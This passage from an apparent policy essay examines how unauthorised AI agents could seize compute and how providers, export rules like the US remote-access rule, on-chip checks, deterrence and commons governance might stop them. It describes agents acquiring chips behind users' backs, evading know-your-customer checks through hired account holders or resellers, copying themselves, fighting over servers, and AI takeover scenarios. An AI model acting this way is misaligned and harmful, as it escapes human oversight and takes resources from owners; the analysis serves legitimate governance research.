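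A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If it has the same error rates and examines only the 1,010 flagged jobs, about 11 alarms remain, and 91% of them are right. But two checks based on power may make the same mistakes. The facility meter detects a regular cycle, so a harmless machine with a similar cycle could trigger both. A better second check would use different information, such as the tenant's record of approved agents or a know-your-customer check.

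The provider can also match its response to the reliability of the alarm. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to show users a notice they must acknowledge, rather than block the program. Asking a thousand tenants to confirm what they are running is a nuisance, but cutting off a hospital's booking system over an alarm with a 1% chance of being right could harm patients.

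## Enforcing rules on machines with many owners

A provider that suspects a tenant can demand an explanation or close the account, but the tenant can then open an account with another provider. The world's AI chips belong to cloud companies, AI developers, governments, universities and private individuals in many countries. To keep unauthorised agents off all these machines, an authority would have to find the owners and enforce the same rules on each of them.

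### Where a rule can take hold

Before an agent can run on a rented chip, a factory must make the chip, a dealer must sell it in a server, a data centre must house and power it, a provider must rent it out, and someone must pay. An authority can impose duties on any of these businesses, and each knows something different about where compute goes.

| Point of control | What the business can see | Who escapes |
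|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | How many chips of each type they made, and who first bought them | Later owners, and users of chips from makers outside the authority's reach |
| Sellers | The buyer and the delivery address | Buyers who resell or smuggle |
| Data centres | The servers, their power use and the company that rents the space | Small sites, and sub-tenants of the company that rents the space |
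| Cloud accounts | The customer's name, the chips rented and the hours used | Users of stolen accounts, customers of resellers, and people with their own chips |
| Payments | Who paid which provider, and how much | Users of stolen or donated compute, and anyone who pays from an anonymous wallet |

Chip makers are the easiest to supervise because there are so few of them, but they know the least about the final user. This made it hard for the United States to enforce the limits it placed in the early 2020s on sales of its best AI chips to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose quickly up the list of importers, and that new data centres there supplied compute to customers in China. Some chips apparently got past the controls altogether. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese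 firms’ remote access* mentions advanced Nvidia chips that turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An inspector could compare the two figures and visit a site that uses far more power than its declared chips need. But the operator of the building may not own the servers in it. According to advice on the legal news site Mondaq, such operators may be liable for restricted chips or barred users that reach their halls through tenants or sub-tenants. The advice is that they should know which chips they host, who owns them, who uses them and what for.

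### Checking a customer step by step

The cloud account is the point closest to the agent. Lennart Heim and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), proposed that cloud providers should help to regulate AI by securing their systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and acting against those who break the rules. All of this depends on knowing who the customer is. A thorough know-your-customer check, modelled on those that banks carry out, would go like this:

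1. The customer gives a name, an address and a means of payment. A company also gives its registration number.
2. The provider compares these details with something the customer doesn't control, such as a public company register, or asks a person to show a passport on a live video call.
3. If the customer is a company, the provider finds out who owns it, then who owns the owner, until it reaches a person or a final parent company.
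4. The provider looks for all these names on lists of people and companies that it may not serve.
5. It asks how much compute the customer wants and for what purpose, and sets a limit.
6. It keeps the records and repeats the check when the customer's ownership or use changes.

An agent can get past a provider's checks without forging anything. Suppose the student's agent is trying to get eight more chips. It could order them through the account the student honestly opened. It could pay someone to open a new account, or to register a company whose business the agent then runs by email. The ownership check in step 3 would correctly identify a person as the company's owner. Or the agent could buy from a reseller that rents chips in bulk and has itself passed the check. In each case the provider's records would be accurate but would not show the agent's involvement.

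The check is still useful because it leads to a person the provider can call and a court can fine. If the student has no idea where the eight chips came from, one call exposes the agent. Someone who lends an agent their name for money has to weigh the payment against the penalty. A provider that wanted to catch agents could also ask the account holder to confirm every large increase on a device the agent can't reach. This would stop an agent that acts behind its user's back, but not one whose user approves of what it does or confirms requests without reading them.

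### The American rule on remote access

The US rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" is the most ambitious attempt so far to make businesses trace the users of compute. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop people from getting round existing chip restrictions by using the chips remotely in a third country.

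BIS announced the rule on 15 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, states that BIS filed it for public inspection on 16 November and that it was published and took effect on 19 November. Tom's Hardware gave the starting date as 90 days later, probably confusing it with the deadline for data centres that already provide significant compute to the companies the rule covers. Those data centres have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. Because it is an interim final rule, it applies while BIS is still collecting comments. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) expects the comment period to close on 19 January 2027.

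The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to such companies. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so National Law Review calculates that 758 of them exceed the threshold. For Nvidia's newer B300, 223 chips are enough.

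"Knows" has a broad meaning here. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the seller has to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in the covered countries own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The seller may also have to find out whom those customers serve, because the rule also counts compute rented by a company elsewhere that trains models for a covered company or supplies models to one.

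Other provisions close the obvious ways round the threshold:

- Capacity at several sites counts together if the sites pool their work, even if their only connection is digital.
- A data centre that starts serving covered companies after it has received its chips needs permission for the change. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing them.
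- Sellers that didn't need a licence for a shipment must tell the recipient about this duty, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is exempt. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify for the exemption.

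The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with a US parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. Each report lists the parties, destination, product and quantity, so the reports could give BIS a partial register of the chips in those countries.

Two earlier measures from 2026 took the same approach. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad needs a licence too. In January, a Federal Register rule on chip sales to China set the condition that the buyer screen remote users with "rigorous" customer checks.

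### Doubts about the law

BIS may not have the power to enforce all of its rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS previously advised that export controls didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. BIS now treats a change from a permitted to a forbidden use as a transfer of the chips themselves, which it can regulate. A data centre that challenges the rule in court could cite the earlier advice.

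The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS may license and punish. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). BIS had argued for the bill, but the Senate has not passed it. If the Senate does not vote on the bill before the present Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

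The Chip Security Act would direct BIS to require a location-tracking mechanism in exported advanced chips. According to the advice on Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it with overwhelming support, and senators included a version in their annual defence bill. It would become law only if both chambers passed the same text and the president signed it.

### What the rule can and cannot trace

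These measures target foreign companies, not AI agents. An agent has no headquarters or parent company, so the rule can apply only to the company whose account the agent uses. If an unauthorised agent rented 2,000 H100s in Norway through a Norwegian furniture company, neither the seller nor the data centre would need a licence. The rule also doesn't cover chips in data centres in the United States.

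It does show that a government can get information about the users of compute from businesses several steps removed from those users, because the businesses fear losing their supply or their licence. Outlook India, citing CNBC, reports that sellers of Nvidia chips warned specialised cloud providers that they could lose access to the chips if they rented even part of their capacity to Chinese firms. That warning is stricter than the rule, which has a threshold and allows for licences. Before the rule, Nvidia's reported position was only to refuse sales to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies.

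An authority could use the same pressure to make providers look for agents, but the information would become less reliable at each step in the chain of customers. If the seller, the data centre and a reseller each identify their own customers correctly 90% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or 73%. Finding agents also depends on a further link, from a company to the program that uses its account, which BIS does not require anyone to check.

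The rule's history also suggests that such gaps close slowly. In October 2023, the United States extended its chip controls to sales in third countries "for an entity" based in China. BIS took three years to issue a rule that plainly covered renting, although it now maintains that the old wording already applied where a Chinese company was the main remote user. An agent with money could exploit a new gap much sooner than human companies exploited this one, because it would need only an account, while they needed contracts, buildings and power lines.

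The US government can use the rule to set conditions for data centres around the world because most advanced AI chips contain US technology. It would have less power to do this if buyers could get comparable chips elsewhere. As of December 2026, the rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so nobody yet knows how accurate the information from data centres will be.

### Checks built into the chip

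Businesses can give false information about where their chips are and what the chips are doing, so researchers have proposed that the chips themselves provide some of the evidence, with the signing keys already used for attestation. The proposals cover location, permission to run, and records of use.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number and measures how long the chip takes to sign the number with its secret key and return it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 800 kilometres and the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. Slow equipment can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because another computer near the server could then answer in its place.

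Even a perfect location check doesn't identify the user. A chip can be in Singapore, where it should be, and serve a customer in any country. The Chip Security Act therefore could not replace the rule on remote access, though that rule would be easier to enforce if BIS knew where the chips were.

Under a licensing scheme, a chip would run at full speed only while it held a signed permit, which might expire after three months. The authority could then stop a stolen chip without finding it, by refusing to renew the permit. But every other chip in the scheme would depend on the same renewals. If the authority lost its signing key, made a mistake or came under political pressure, it could shut down a hospital's chips too. An intruder who stole the key could issue permits to anyone.

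Yonadav Shavit set out a scheme for records of use in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). While a chip trains a model, it occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model's weights. The owner keeps a record of the training. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips and test whether the declared training would have produced the fingerprints they find. They don't have to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips took part in a forbidden training run and still hold the evidence, a sample of n chips includes at least one of them with a probability of

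1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of chips took part in a prohibited training run, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% took part, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips for the same chance. The calculation assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are, so Shavit's scheme also requires someone to track chips from the factory onwards.

Like the power meters, this scheme is designed to detect training. The chip would record the same fingerprint whether a trained model served a hospital clerk or an unauthorised agent. Inspectors could still use fingerprints to identify an agent running a banned or stolen model, if they had that model's fingerprint and the agent hadn't altered the weights.

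Location checks are the closest to being deployed. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it was developing optional monitoring software for data centres. Such software helps an honest owner find missing chips, but a smuggler won't install it. Compulsory permits and tamper-proof records of training remain proposals, and they would have to withstand owners with physical access to the chip and plenty of time to attack it.

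### How many chips stay outside the rules

No enforcement system will cover every chip. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, a system that covered 99% of them would miss 200,000. The actual total is probably higher by now. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, and that this total was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026.

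| Share covered | Left out of 20 million | Left out of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| 99.6% | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 50,000 |

If an authority covers 99% of 20 million chips, 200,000 are left out. With a stock of 50 million, it would need to cover 99.6% to leave out no more than that, and 99% coverage would leave out 500,000. That many H100s have about 12,500 times the computing power that Anthropic calculated for a network of two million hijacked household devices.

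Checks built into new chips would take years to reach such coverage, because they don't affect chips already in use. If the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and nobody retires old chips, chips sold before the requirement would make up 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. Their share would fall below 1% only after almost four years, even if every new chip complies. Slower growth would lengthen the wait, unless owners scrapped their old chips quickly.

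Most uncovered chips have owners who use them, so an agent would still have to rent them or break into them. Their value to the agent also depends on how they are distributed. Half a million chips in one secret data centre could run or train the largest models, but the same number scattered among small owners would be much less useful for a large model.

Suppose an agent has to run the trillion-parameter model, which needs thirteen chips, with each chip in a different place. Each chip can hold one slice of the model and pass its results to the next. If each connection adds a delay of 20 milliseconds, each token takes at least 260 milliseconds (13 × 20), so the agent gets fewer than four tokens a second however fast the chips are. Within a single server, engineers often split each layer across all the chips instead, which requires the chips to exchange results about twice per layer. For a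 60-layer model split this way across the thirteen places, the same delays would add up to 2.4 seconds per token.

Scattered chips are also less reliable as a group. If each of the thirteen is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all thirteen are available at once only 51% of the time. The agent could keep spare copies of each slice, but it would then need more chips.

Slow connections hamper training even more. In the simplest method, the machines share their changes to the model after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, those changes total 2,000 GB, which takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Developers have methods that share changes less often or compress them, so training over ordinary connections is possible, but it takes much more time and effort than in one building.

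Almost none of these problems apply to small models. The 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in Palisade's tests fits on one chip, so half a million scattered chips could each run a copy. A system with 99% coverage would therefore limit agents that depend on the largest models much more than it would limit many weaker agents.

### Privacy, cost and innovation

When an authority makes providers check more customers, it learns more about people who have done nothing wrong. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued in November 2026 that governments should be sceptical of broad know-your-customer duties for AI. Its main example is a duty on AI developers to ask business customers about their cybersecurity work, but most of its objections also apply to companies that rent out chips.

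Cato objects on privacy grounds that such records would reveal a company's plans and its clients' unrepaired weaknesses. Anyone who broke into a developer's records would find a list of targets that existed only because the law required it. Researchers and journalists who know their questions are logged might also stop asking them, or switch to foreign or openly released models.

A provider of compute can avoid much of this by recording less. To enforce a limit on chips, it needs the customer's identity and the number of chip-hours, but not the prompts or the programs. The law could also require the provider to delete the records after a fixed time. These measures answer the objection for rules about quantity, but they don't help an authority that wants to know whether a tenant is running an unauthorised agent, because the evidence for that is largely in the prompts and programs.

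Cato points to the cost of the US rules that make banks report cash transactions above $10,000. It writes that in a single year, compliance cost $59 billion and the rules produced 28 million reports, but only 275 investigations by the tax authority. That is about one investigation for every 100,000 reports, and about $215 million per investigation. The figures leave out investigations by other agencies and crimes that the rules deterred, so they probably understate the benefits. But they fit the pattern that most alarms are false when offenders are rare.

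Cato also expects offenders to evade the checks. Bank customers split large deposits into amounts below $10,000, and AI users could split their work across accounts and providers even more easily. Under the US rule on remote access, a covered company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. It would then have 7,000 chips without taking any data centre over the threshold, provided that no centre had another covered customer and the centres did not pool their work. Cato concludes that such a regime would "filter for candor, more so than criminality". This is convincing if providers rely on what customers write about themselves, but less so if providers check those statements against public registers and the measured use of their own chips.

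Cato would first try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity instead of new checks. Better security works against both agents and people. Penalties are harder to apply to agents, because an agent can't pay a fine in any ordinary sense and may not care about one. Penalties therefore have to fall on a person responsible for the agent, and the authority can find that person only if somebody has recorded who holds the account.

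The objection about innovation is that small companies would bear a disproportionate share of the cost, which would protect the largest AI companies from competition. A high threshold mostly solves this for customers. At $2 per chip per hour, someone who rents 758 H100s pays about $36,000 a day, so filling in a form adds little to their costs. Small cloud providers are worse off, because they have to understand a 132-page rule and trace their customers' owners with far fewer lawyers than the biggest companies have.

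But a threshold high enough to exempt small customers also exempts most agents. Kimi K2 runs on 16 chips, so 758 H100s could run 47 installations of it, each serving many agents at once. An authority would have to set the threshold at 16 chips, or $768 a day, to notice a single new installation. It would have to check everyone who rents even one chip, including the student, to notice an agent with a small model. Cato accepts customer checks for partners that get early access to the most capable AI systems, because few people are affected and the risk is high. The case for checks is much weaker at one chip, where they would affect many ordinary customers and an agent could still pass by using an honest customer's account.

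A compromise would be to separate identity from use. A bank or public office could verify a customer once and issue a digital token that lets the holder rent up to a set number of chips. Providers would see the token but not the customer's name, which a court could order the issuer to reveal. If providers reported the chips rented under each token, the issuer could notice a customer who split an order among ten providers. The issuer would then hold a list of who rents compute and how much, which is less revealing than a log of prompts but would still attract thieves.

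## Is a strong central authority the only remedy?

The second step of the argument is that only a strong central authority could stop competing agents from seizing compute. An enforcement system that misses 1% of the world's chips leaves hundreds of thousands of them to whoever can get access. "Strong", "central" and "only" need to be tested separately, because an authority might need to be strong but not central, or might be useful without being the only remedy.

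### The case for a common power

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that people can't keep the peace without a sovereign. People who are roughly equal in strength and want the same things have reason to fear one another, so even someone content with a modest share may attack first. Promises help little, because whoever keeps one first can't be sure the other side will do the same. Anyone who disarms while others stay armed is left open to attack, so everyone has to disarm at the same time, under a ruler who can punish anyone who breaks the agreement.

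The two companies whose agents compete for chips to design a battery are in a similar position. If one company makes its agent leave unused chips alone, it only helps the other. Either company would gladly accept a rule that bound them both, and a central authority could guarantee that both followed it.

Bostrom extends the argument to the whole world. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he says a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI would qualify. A singleton could end arms races that no participant can safely quit on its own. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could stop evolution from eliminating everything people value. The same reasoning applies to selection among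 AI agents, since persuading most agents to hold back leaves more room for those that expand.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), also by Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. One ball might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody would use a destructive technology.

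If the hypothesis is true, the amount of control needed depends on the kind of danger. If a single agent with a few thousand stolen chips could cause a catastrophe, an authority would have to stop nearly every attempt. If a million agents each did slight harm by taking a little more than their share, the authority would have to change the behaviour of most of them but could overlook a few. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The cases of compute being taken so far are closer to ordinary theft, which societies survive without preventing every case.

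### How strong it would have to be

An authority can discourage taking without making it impossible. Suppose an agent gains g if it takes compute unseen and loses F if the authority catches it, which happens with probability q. The agent does better to refrain when

q × F ≥ (1 − q) × g

This is the same as q ≥ g ÷ (g + F), so the necessary chance of detection depends on what the agent could lose compared with what it could gain.

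| Gain if unseen | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 92% |

If an agent gains 10 from a successful theft and loses 90 when caught, the authority can deter it by catching one theft in ten. The authority has to catch half of them if the agent has only 10 to lose.

Many agents have little to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that threats barely deter an AI system that already expects its developer to shut it down. Suppose an agent has access worth 90 but sees a 90% chance of losing it anyway. A penalty then takes away only 9 in expectation, and the authority needs a 53% chance of catching the agent to deter it. Copying also weakens threats. An agent that sends one of its hundred copies to take some chips risks only that copy, unless the authority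 can trace it back to the other 99.

The authority also has to punish the right party. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom worked through an example in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Two herders share a meadow, and each earns 10 if both limit their herds. A herder who cheats while the other doesn't earns 11, so a fine of 2 would deter cheating if the authority always judged correctly. If it judges each herder correctly only 70% of the time, an honest herder expects 10 − 0.3 × 2, or 9.4, and a cheat expects 11 − 0.7 × 2, or 9.6. A herder then does better by cheating, even though the authority can fine either of them. The authority has to be right at least 75% of the time to remove the advantage of cheating.

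A detector whose alarms are mostly false, like the one in the earlier example of a provider with a million jobs, can still meet this condition. It flags so few of the harmless jobs that honest tenants would rarely be penalised. The penalty would therefore still deter, because tenants would keep a strong reason to stay honest, but it would be unfair to the innocent tenants who are flagged.

Identifying who is responsible for an attack may be harder when the stakes are highest. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND, in which participants played senior US officials after a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting alone. Many thought present capabilities would be insufficient for such an attack.

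Deterrence also fails with agents that don't weigh consequences, such as an agent that expands because of a bug. An authority has to restrain these agents with limits they can't exceed, such as quotas and isolation.

### Whether it has to be central

Several independent providers can together detect the use of stolen access often enough to deter it. Suppose an agent uses stolen access at six providers, each with a 2% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%, which exceeds the 10% in the second row of the table.

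The penalty is harder to decentralise. Suppose the agent's access is worth 90, spread evenly over the six providers. If only the provider that notices the theft closes its account, the agent loses 15, and the chance of detection needed to deter theft rises to 40%. To restore the full penalty, the other five providers have to learn about the theft and act on it. They could do this through a shared list of offenders, without a central authority giving them orders. But the list also makes errors more harmful, since one mistaken entry could lead all six providers to close a hospital's accounts.

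One body can also set or check rules without owning the machines. In nuclear power, states and companies own the reactors, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. A system for compute could divide the work similarly. Its weakness would be that a country could refuse inspection or ignore the shared list. The others would then need a way to apply pressure, such as withholding chips, but they could agree to do this together without creating a world government.

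### Cooperation without a ruler

Hobbes allowed an exception for kings. He observed that they have no ruler above them and constantly point weapons at one another, but thought this caused less misery than a war of all against all, because kings protect their subjects' work. Game theory describes more exactly when rivals can keep the peace without a ruler.

Suppose two agents share a server day after day. Each can respect the other's half or grab some of it. If both respect the division, each gets R = 3 a day. If both grab, each gets P = 1. If only one grabs, it gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, grabbing is the better move on any single day, whatever the other agent does.

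Repetition can change the result. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other grabs, and then grabs forever. Let δ be the weight of tomorrow's payoff compared with today's, which falls if the agents may not meet again. Continued cooperation is worth R ÷ (1 − δ), while grabbing brings T today and P on every later day. Cooperation is at least as good when

R ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ T + δ × P ÷ (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

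δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.5. If the agents have no other reason to discount the future, they can cooperate as long as they are at least 50% likely to meet again the next day.

An agent that its user will delete tonight may fall below the threshold, but the company that rents the machine probably won't. A provider can therefore make cooperation easier by tracking each tenant's conduct over months, so that a company's agents share one reputation. Each side must also be able to see who grabbed compute. Even above the threshold, two agents may not cooperate, because if each expects the other to grab, each still does best by grabbing.

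The condition fails if one move can eliminate the rival. An agent that permanently locks the other out gets 5 every day, worth 5 ÷ (1 − δ), while cooperation is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − δ), so elimination is better however much the agent cares about the future. The risk of failure can still deter it. If a failed attempt leaves the attacker with nothing, attacking is better than cooperating only when the chance of success is above 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

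This explains why isolation matters even to agents that would prefer to cooperate. In Anthropic's experiment, the three agents that fought over one server could disable one another's accounts. An owner who isolates the agents prevents this kind of attack, which repeated interaction cannot discourage.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein apply similar reasoning to conflict between people and capable AI systems. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company has reason to switch off a system whose goals differ from its own, and such a system has reason to resist. In their model of a single confrontation, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

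A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead want the law to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. A person could then pay an AI in compute to invent a vaccine, and either could sue if the other failed to deliver. In the model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but trade can continue as long as nobody attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 a successful attack would bring.

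The model ignores discounting, and even slight discounting can mean that no number of trades is enough. Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just mean that more trades are necessary, which is too optimistic. If each trade counts for δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. When δ is 0.999, the whole series is worth only 3,000.

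This requirement is easier to meet when trade is more frequent. If the agents traded once a day and had no other reason to discount future gains, trade would need at least an 80% chance of surviving each year. If they traded once an hour, a chance of about 0.5% would be enough, because the gains would arrive much sooner.

Trade also protects people only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI that could win without losing anything, and needed nothing from people, would have no reason to hold back. They think this point may be far off because of comparative advantage. Even an AI better than people at maintaining data centres might pay them to do it, so that it could use its own compute for more valuable work.

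These rights would lead agents to buy some of the compute they would otherwise take, but they wouldn't limit how much compute an agent acquires or how many copies of itself it runs. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right to reproduce. They also oppose a broad right to privacy, which could hide dangerous capabilities, and would make an AI's legal rights conditional on not using its wealth to become better able to harm people. The proposal still relies on authority, though through ordinary law instead of a special ruler for compute, because courts would have to enforce the contracts and some public body would have to detect forbidden copying.

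Arbel and colleagues, including Salib and Goldstein, propose a legal entity called an "A-corp" to hold an agent's resources. People would own it, but AI systems would run it. It could own compute and money, and it could act only through a secure digital certificate that links every action to a human owner. An AI manager could give other agents limited permissions under this certificate, so that one could order supplies without being able to sell the company's assets.

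An A-corp would also remain a stable legal target even if the agents inside it copied themselves or merged. Its managers would have reason to give power only to agents that shared their goals, because other agents might squander its assets. A-corps that chose badly would run out of compute and disappear. A court could take the assets of an A-corp that caused harm, so the agents that depended on those assets would have reason to prevent such harm.

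In the deterrence formula, those assets are the loss F. An A-corp with assets of 90 refrains from a theft worth 10 if the chance of detection is at least 10%. If its managers divide the assets among nine A-corps and use one for the theft, that one risks only 10, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises to 50%. The law would have to treat companies under common control as one or require each to hold a minimum amount of assets. Thieves could also steal certificates, and an agent that ran entirely on stolen machines would have no reason to set up an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and discuss a registry and legal mandates.

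### Defence by many owners

Owners can also protect their machines against any agent, regardless of who made it or what its goals are. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* contrasts this approach with confining an AI at its source. If these defences worked well enough, they would also stop people who misuse obedient AI systems, and would make openly released models less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient instead of slowing progress.

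Defenders can stop an agent from spreading without securing every machine. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the agent adds 10% more copies a day and owners remove 5%. If copies choose targets at random, securing half of the machines cuts the copying rate to 5% and stops the growth. Securing more than half makes the number of copies shrink. However, attackers soon stop choosing at random and can concentrate on the machines that remain open.

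Those machines may stay unsecured because their owners bear only part of the cost of an attack. If securing an old server costs its owner $5, saves the owner $3 and saves everyone else $20, the owner has no financial reason to do it. A government could pay part of the bill or make owners liable for attacks launched from neglected machines. Either measure requires some public authority, but not the power to approve which programs run.

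The businesses that agents deal with could also help with defence. Each agent could carry an identifier that links it to a responsible person or marks it as independent. Providers and banks could refuse agents that had committed crimes and freeze their money. Lawful independent agents could continue to trade, which would give them a reason to remain lawful. A ban on all independent agents might make matters worse by leaving crime as their only source of income.

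An identification system would have to let people stay anonymous when they have good reason to. An anonymous account with access to thousands of chips is much more dangerous than an anonymous writer, who can post without obtaining any compute. The system could therefore require identification for large compute purchases but not for ordinary speech. It would fail at any seller that accepts anyone, because agents refused elsewhere would go there.

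### A balance among AI systems

If several powerful AI systems exist, they might prevent any one of them from taking all the compute. The strongest may be able to defeat each rival separately but still lose to a coalition. The weaker systems have reason to form one, because any of them could be attacked next.

Whether rivals can together outmatch the leading system depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose all the systems grow at the same rate and the leader started four months early. If capacity doubles every four months, the leader is twice as strong as each rival, and three rivals together outmatch it. If capacity doubles every month, the leader is sixteen times as strong, and outmatching it takes seventeen rivals. A balance of power is therefore more likely when systems improve slowly and the leader's head start is short. Training a new large model currently takes months, which slows improvement,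 but an agent that could improve itself without retraining might escape this limit.

In a draft on whether one AI or several will prevail, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concentrate on timing. In their simplest model, the first system eliminates the second if

attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how far the second system's development trails the first's. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the lag is 15 days and a defence takes 3, the second system is ready after 18 days and survives. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, it does not survive. The attacker has the advantage in this model, because even if the second system prepares a defence as fast as the first prepares an attack, it still loses if it starts later.

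Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would be safer if several systems survived than if only one did. If one in ten AI systems shares human values, a single winner has a 10% chance of sharing them, while a large population would contain many allies. But a tenth of the population may be too few to protect anyone, and people could become casualties of wars among the rest. They also suspect that attack may be faster than defence and that the lag may be longer than the attack. If so, several systems probably won't survive.

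A balance of power also does little for those too weak to take part in it. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved a rough balance among themselves by dividing up Poland. Rival AI systems could likewise avoid war by dividing the hospital's chips among themselves.

### Compute as a commons

In her book, Ostrom criticises the belief that only a strong central authority, or only private ownership, can save a shared resource. She collected cases in which users had governed such a resource themselves, sometimes for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, no one could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and neighbours could easily check that this rule was followed. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers listed the good fishing sites, drew lots for a starting place and moved to the next site each day, so everyone got a turn at the best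 ones.

In the long-lasting arrangements, it was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most users could help to change them. Users or people answerable to them watched for cheating, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Users had cheap ways to settle disputes, and the government let them make their own rules. Larger systems consisted of smaller ones, each with its own responsibilities.

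A university cluster could work this way. Research groups could agree on shares, rotate access to the best chips and publish a record of who used what. If an agent took too much one night, its group could lose priority for a day, or access for a month after repeated offences. The groups know one another and expect to share the cluster for years, so their δ is high.

A public cloud lacks many of these conditions. Its tenants don't know one another, new ones arrive every minute, and an agent can reappear under another name. Salib and Goldstein accept that informal rules work well in close communities, like those of the neighbours the legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied, who settle disputes without courts. But they expect an economy full of capable AI systems to be too large and impersonal for such rules. A mild first penalty is also unsuitable when the first offence could be irreversible,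 such as copying an agent to a machine beyond anyone's reach. Nesting could help, with each cluster governing its own members and a larger body handling agents that move between clusters. That body would still need some power over the clusters.

### The dangers of the authority itself

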